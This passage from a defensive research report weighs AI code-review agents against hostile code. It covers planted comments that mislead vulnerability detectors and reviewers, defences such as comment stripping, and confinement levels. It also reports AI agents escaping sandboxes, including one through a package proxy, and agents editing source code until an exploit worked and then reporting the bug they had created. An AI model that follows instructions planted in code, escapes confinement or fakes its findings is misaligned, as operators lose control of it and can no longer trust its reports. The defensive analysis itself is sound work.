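| Separate analysis of the code without comments | 50% | 0% | 50% | 96% |
| Filter that removes unverifiable comments | 2.5% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Warnings barely helped three of the four detectors. The detectors often cited the warning and then accepted the comment anyway. Other studies found that warnings helped some models but failed or backfired on others. In Thornton's test, a warning cut the number of detections lost to fixed comments from 14 to 4. Against the attack by Shahriar and colleagues, the more explicit of two warnings cut the success rate from 33% to 9% on GPT-5.2 and from 45% to 6% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but raised it from 16% to 25% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. An operator loses little by adding a warning but should test it on the model in use.

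In separate analysis, the detector first examines the code with the comments removed, then receives that analysis in a second call along with the commented code. This protected VulnLLM-R completely but gave VulTrial almost no protection. In VulTrial, one agent reports flaws, another defends the code as its author would, and a review board decides. These later agents could overrule the comment-free analysis, and the defending agent drew its arguments from the planted comments.

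Bug-hunting harnesses that use an agent to disprove each finding have a similar weakness. The agent looks for reasons to dismiss the finding, and a hostile author can supply them. Giving the agent a copy of the code without comments would make it harder to mislead.

The filter is a separate language model that reads each comment and deletes any whose claims it cannot check against the visible code. It let through less than 3% of the attacks, but Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested it only on comments saved from earlier attacks and did not let the attacker revise them to get past the filter. Since the filter is itself a language model reading hostile text, an attacker who could study it would probably get more than 3% of attacks through. The filter would also delete honest comments about how the rest of a program behaves, because those cannot be verified from a single file.

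Removing all of the author's prose from a pull request gives an attacker fewer ways to mislead the reviewer. When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the description, the reviewers stopped approving 16 of the 32 successful attacks. When they also deleted the commit message and code comments, the reviewers stopped approving 12 of the other 16. The last four had also passed with a bland description, so the deception no longer had an effect.

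Thornton advises against stripping comments because it removes useful context. Honest comments must help sometimes, but the evidence that removing them does much harm is weak. DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% without them, but a difference of that size was not statistically significant in Thornton's own test. DeepSeek also scored 89% on the original code with no comments, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better with the comments removed.

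An operator can review the code twice, once with comments and once without, and report everything that either review finds. Thornton's version caught 96.1% of the vulnerabilities. If ordinary software combines the two lists, a planted comment can't remove a finding from the comment-free review, so total detection can't fall below what that review achieves alone. This requires a second review and probably produces more false alarms, which Thornton did not measure. An attacker could still mislead both reviews through function names and text inside the program.

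### Checks that do not depend on the author's word

Thornton got the best results by running static analysers first and then asking the models to verify what the analysers had flagged. Detection rose to 96.9%, and the models caught 27 of the 57 vulnerabilities they had previously missed. The test favoured this method, because Thornton included only vulnerabilities that static analysis can find.

Liu and Gao found much less benefit, with correct notes from their analyser raising accuracy by only about 2 points. They scored the models on repaired functions as well as vulnerable ones, so a hint that made a model flag everything would not have raised accuracy. Static analysis probably helps most when it points out a flaw the model would have overlooked, and much less when the model has to decide whether a suspicious line is a problem.

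The main advantage of static analysis against a hostile author is that the operator runs it. Some of the most effective comments in *ALIBI* cited results from analysis tools that nobody had run. An operator who has the tool's real output does not need to rely on the author's account of it.

Real tools also give false reassurance, for example when an analyser misreads a check. Liu and Gao therefore had a separate model call verify each note and list those the code contradicted. With false assurances present, this raised DeepSeek's detection of vulnerable functions from 54% to 66% on previously unseen functions. Qwen-plus, from Alibaba, gained 6 points, which was not statistically significant. Rewording the notes inside the main prompt initially gave an 18-point gain, but this fell to 8 points on unseen functions and was no longer significant.

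A verification step can still be fooled if it reads the code author's prose. CodeRabbit sometimes checked a concern by searching the file for the name of a protective function. In one of the attacks by Alexopoulos and colleagues, the search found that name in a planted comment, and CodeRabbit dropped a correct finding although the code was as vulnerable as before. A search that ignores comments would have avoided this. The attacks failed in only one of the 16 cases CodeRabbit reviewed. In that case, the change brought back a call that runs text as code, and CodeRabbit flagged the call in every round, regardless of the description.

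A working proof is harder to dispute. If a malformed archive crashes the library inside the sandbox, no comment in the code can change that result. But a proof can only support the verdict "vulnerable". If a comment steers a hunter away from the size field, the hunter never tries the archive, and its report looks the same as one from a hunter that tried everything and found nothing.

### Why an unreadable answer means "not cleared"

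Some of the frontier models that Cloudflare tested returned garbled text or refused to answer at 1,000 notices or more. A pipeline that blocks code only when it receives the word "malicious" lets code through when the model returns garbled text, so an attacker who cannot persuade the model can confuse it instead. The pipeline should clear code only when it receives a complete answer in the expected format, and treat everything else as "not cleared".

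Models can also give unusable answers when nobody is trying to cause them. In Liu and Gao's tests, Moonshot AI's model Kimi K2.6 gave no verdict in 24 of 369 answers (6.5%). Liu and Gao counted a missing verdict as wrong, which is also the right default for a security check.

The same rule should apply when a review runs out of time or covers only part of the code. Cloudflare had to shorten 47 of its scripts to fit the models' context windows. A clean verdict on a shortened script does not cover the part that was cut, so the harness should record which files the model read and list the rest as not cleared.

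This rule lets an attacker waste people's time by submitting code that produces unreadable answers. Retrying once or twice will resolve many of these cases, but the harness must not keep asking until it gets an approval. When Alexopoulos and colleagues repeated the reviews that had approved their malicious requests, Claude Code approved them again 76% of the time and CodeRabbit 66%. The attackers needed only one approval, so a harness that retries after a rejection gives them extra chances. The harness may retry after an unreadable answer, but it should never let a retry replace "vulnerable" with "safe".

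## Whether to run such tools on hostile code at all

One way to avoid both escaped sandboxes and false verdicts is to keep agents away from hostile code altogether. The AI Now Institute, which ran the Friendly Fire demonstration, comes close to recommending this. It addresses its advice to organizations with safety-critical operations that rely on open-source libraries or take in other outside data. It advises against letting any AI agent take in untrusted data if even one of these conditions holds:

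- The agent can execute arbitrary code.
- The agent has access to security-critical environments, including its host machine, configuration files and remote services.
- An automated pipeline processes the agent's output without sanitizing it, which means removing anything harmful first.
- The agent's output informs security or safety-critical decisions.

The AI Now Institute also discourages stricter set-ups that rely on hurried developers to approve each action. In its short summary, it goes further and advises unconditionally against using agents for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure.

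### Four premises

Milanov and Khlaaf reach this position by ruling out the alternatives. They argue that no model update can cure prompt injection, that attackers can escape sandboxes, that requiring human approval for each action defeats the purpose of automation, and that removing an agent's abilities makes it much less useful. If all four claims hold without qualification, every way of making the agent safe either fails or leaves an agent that isn't worth running.

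The claim about models has the strongest support. Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% within 100 adaptive attempts. It concedes that protection inside the model will never be complete. Cloudflare also found Mythos Preview's refusals unreliable. The model declined to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed after an unrelated change to the project's environment. An operator should therefore plan for a hostile library to succeed in steering the agent.

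The claim about sandboxes is also true, but it doesn't show that confinement is futile. Suppose a share *h* of the updates a company reviews is hostile. On a developer's workstation, a hostile update causes a loss *L* if the agent runs the planted program, which happens with probability *r*. In a sandbox, the company should assume that the program runs, because the tool builds everything. The program then does serious damage only if it escapes, with probability *e*, and the loss after an escape is *M*. The expected losses per review are:

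- workstation: *h* × *r* × *L*
- sandbox: *h* × *e* × *M*

Confinement is useless only if *e* is close to 1 and *M* is about as large as *L*. If, for illustration, an attacker fools the agent one time in five and escapes the sandbox one time in a hundred, the sandbox cuts the expected loss by a factor of 20 even when *M* equals *L*. If the sandbox runs on a separate machine with nothing valuable on it, *M* is also smaller.

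Milanov and Khlaaf give no estimate of *e* because their demonstration stopped before any escape. Other evidence shows that *e* is above zero. By early August 2026, OpenAI was investigating further escapes by its agents after the one it disclosed in July, according to Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026). GitLab (2026) traces the July escape to a package proxy, a service that fetches software for machines without an internet connection. The sandbox could not reach the internet, but the agent gained access to the proxy, which could.

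The evidence also suggests that *e* is well below 1 for a good virtual machine. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model wrote a browser exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The model also found a flaw in virtual machine software that would let a hostile virtual machine crash its host, but could not turn it into a working exploit. Anthropic has released stronger models since, so the gap may have narrowed.

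Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes harness logs that show the same model trying many times to escape the Firefox browser's sandbox by a route that outside researchers had used in earlier years. The attempts failed because Mozilla had since closed that route with one design change. The hosting company Vercel, which runs customers' code in Firecracker micro-VMs, offers up to $50,000 for a flaw that exposes one customer's data to another, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. A reward of that size suggests that Vercel considers such flaws possible but rare.

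### Moving human review to the end

Milanov and Khlaaf are right that people make poor reviewers of individual commands, since even fresh testers stopped only 17% of the dangerous ones. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) add a case from IBM, where they tested a company's assistant for handling GitHub issues by attacking it. When a user tagged an issue for the agent, the assistant's developers treated that as consent to everything the agent then did. But an issue can contain text that GitHub doesn't display and the agent still reads, so the user could not know what they were consenting to.

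People can also review the agent's results and let the sandbox limit its commands. They then make far fewer decisions, but the results have to be worth reviewing. Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, usually hedged with words such as "potentially". Mythos Preview produced fewer hedged findings than earlier models, partly because it could combine several minor flaws into one working exploit. Other models often found the same bugs but stopped before showing that they were exploitable.

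Proofs can mislead as well. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes agents that edited the source code until their exploit worked, then reported the bug they had created. Others proved something trivial, for example that a function for running commands does run commands. Cloudflare now puts each finding through these checks:

1. Before filing anything, the hunter must state who the attacker is and which boundary the flaw lets them cross.
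2. The hunter supplies a proposed patch and a proof, written as a test that runs against the original, unedited code.
3. Ordinary software confirms that the files the hunter cites exist and that the patch and the test are well formed.
4. A separate agent tries to disprove the claim.
5. A second system, running on a different model, merges duplicates and judges whether an attacker could reach the flaw in production.
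6. A person reviews any patch before it goes into the code.

By June 2026, Cloudflare's hunters had produced 20,799 candidates, and 12,057 had survived validation. Another harness added 1,784. The second system then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings as low-risk or filed against the wrong project, which left 7,245 for engineers. Reviewing those is still a lot of work, but a person can much more easily judge a finding that comes with a test and a patch than a command in the middle of a job.

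These checks remove false alarms but don't recover missed bugs. Cloudflare doesn't claim a miss rate because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. A single run of the first version found only about half the bugs that several runs found together. The harness now repeats any hunt that finds nothing. This helps when an agent has crashed, but helps less when a comment in the code has misled it, because the next agent reads the same comment.

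### Which abilities a bug hunt needs

Restrictions can make an agent much less useful. Strict information-flow checks, for example, nearly halved the share of tasks that agents completed. But finding bugs depends far more on some of an agent's abilities than on others.

AI security tools badly need to be able to run code. In Mozilla's first experiments, older models such as GPT-4 read risky code without running it and produced too many false positives for Mozilla to continue on a large scale. Mozilla's current harness writes and runs test cases. Cloudflare saw its biggest jump in quality when it gave its AI bug hunters a sandbox in which to crash programs.

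A hunter needs internet access and credentials much less, and these are what let a steered agent steal a key or contact an attacker. An operator can therefore remove the most dangerous abilities and keep the most useful one. This is the main weakness in Milanov and Khlaaf's last premise, which treats the loss of usefulness as a reason to reject restrictions in general.

Confinement still limits what these tools can do, and Cloudflare's records give some idea of how much. Its agents can request tools they lack by writing to a shared wishlist, and a person supplies the item so that the harness can rerun the task. The agents wrote to the list 25,472 times across 128 repositories. Cloudflare's examples include a build environment, a FreeBSD virtual machine and production configuration files. An operator can safely put the first two inside the sandbox, but the configuration files may contain secrets.

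### The case for confined use

Refusing to use an agent does not keep a library's code off a company's machines. Anthropic notes that developers already install packages from untrusted sources several times a week, and installation can run scripts written by a package's author. If the company will install an update anyway, building it first in a disposable virtual machine is less risky than installing it directly on a laptop.

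This argument does not justify running an agent with a developer's full permissions. In Friendly Fire, the agent started a planted program that would not have run if someone had installed the library by hand. Milanov and Khlaaf also point out that companies may have agents assess every published update automatically, in which case the attack would run with no developer watching.

Attackers have these tools too. *Project Glasswing: When a Model Finds Too Many Bugs* (2026) reports that in a September comparison by Anthropic, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, wrote working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. Attackers can therefore search the same libraries without the vendor's permission, and a company that does not look for the flaws leaves them for someone else to find.

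By July 2026 there was strong evidence that models find serious bugs, although Milanov and Khlaaf described AI's benefits to attackers that month as yet to be substantiated. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single Firefox release. It rated 180 of them high severity based on the type of crash, because it rarely builds a full exploit. Mozilla ran the hunts in parallel in disposable virtual machines, each assigned one file. It has seen fewer than 15 false positives, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*.

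Carlini and colleagues searched for software flaws in containers with no connection to the internet or other systems. About a thousand runs against the OpenBSD operating system cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary network connections.

These successes show that confined agents can find real bugs, but not that they can withstand code written to attack them. Mozilla scanned its own browser, Carlini and colleagues scanned established open-source projects, and Cloudflare scanned its own code and the projects it depends on. Cloudflare's sandbox would also be too weak for hostile code, because it relies on Linux namespaces, which share the host's kernel, and starting it inside Docker means switching off two of Docker's protections.

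Cloudflare has since begun to offer the service to customers. Sanderson, Crisp and colleagues explain in *Introducing context-aware vulnerability discovery and remediation with Cloudflare Managed Defense* that the harness logs each tool call and checks it against an access policy before the call runs. The model cannot apply its own patches, and Cloudflare's staff check the output before the customer sees it. The harness is also meant to treat source code as evidence, not as instructions. No model can guarantee that, but the checks on tool calls work even if the model follows instructions in the code.

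Eykholt and colleagues used hostile input to take control of the container that ran the GitHub assistant, and found that it could reach stored copies of other customers' repositories. They also got into the container behind a second product, which placed no limits on outgoing traffic. They recommend isolation, restricted network access, narrow permissions and monitoring, but do not advise companies to stop using agents. Both products lacked basic confinement, so their failures are better evidence for these measures than for giving up on sandboxes.

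### One library update at three levels

Suppose the company now uses the archive library, and the maintainer publishes an update. The company wants a tool to compare the update with the version it already runs before deciding whether to install it.

| Level | What the tool can find | What a hostile update can still do | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | Flaws and suspicious changes visible in the files | Mislead the report | More human time to separate real findings from false ones |
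| Building and testing in a disposable virtual machine, without network or credentials | The same, plus bugs confirmed by a proof and some of what the update does when it runs | Mislead the report, fake test output, waste computing time or attack the virtual machine's software | Building and maintaining the environment, hours of computing, and missed bugs that depend on absent services |
| A full agent on a workstation | The same, plus behaviour that depends on live services | Anything the developer's account can do | Almost no set-up, but the developer's keys and files are at risk |

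**Reading only** works better for an update than for an unfamiliar library, because the old version provides a comparison. Ordinary software can list every added file, so a new compiled program or installation script stands out without judgment by the model. The tool cannot detect code that arrives only at installation, as in Mozilla's 0DIN demonstration. To keep this level safe, the harness must give the model only tools for reading and searching, inside a container that can connect only to the model.

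When the harness cuts the disposable virtual machine's network access, it must also cut off any package proxy, because OpenAI's agent escaped through one. Anthropic recommends pinning every dependency to the version used in production. One team's scan reported a vulnerability that existed only because the agent had downloaded an older version of a library.

Cloudflare's initial scan of a project of about 30,000 lines takes three to four hours, so Cloudflare runs full scans periodically and suggests smaller harnesses for individual changes. The virtual machine also gives the company a record of what the update tried to do, such as contact an unknown server. But a careful attacker can write code that detects a test environment and does nothing harmful there.

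Running the tool on a workstation is realistic and convenient. Anthropic describes a team of penetration testers who let the agent send requests to a running application and read its traffic logs, which brought the share of true findings close to 100%. However, an operator can also run a test copy of the application inside an isolated network. The workstation's main remaining advantage is that nobody has to build that network, and saving that work doesn't justify exposing a developer's keys to untrusted code.

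Taken literally, the AI Now Institute's recommendation permits none of the three levels. It rules out the workstation because the agent there can run code and access the host machine. It rules out the virtual machine, however strong the isolation, because the agent can still run code. A read-only tool avoids the first two conditions, and the third if the harness sanitizes its report. It is still ruled out because the company is running the review to decide whether an update is safe to install, which is a security decision.

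A company could still address most of the concern behind the last condition by letting findings delay an update but never letting a clean report speed one up. A hostile author would then gain nothing by silencing the tool, as long as reviewers did not become less careful when it found nothing. The same rule would protect the company at the second level, where the added danger is an escape from the virtual machine.
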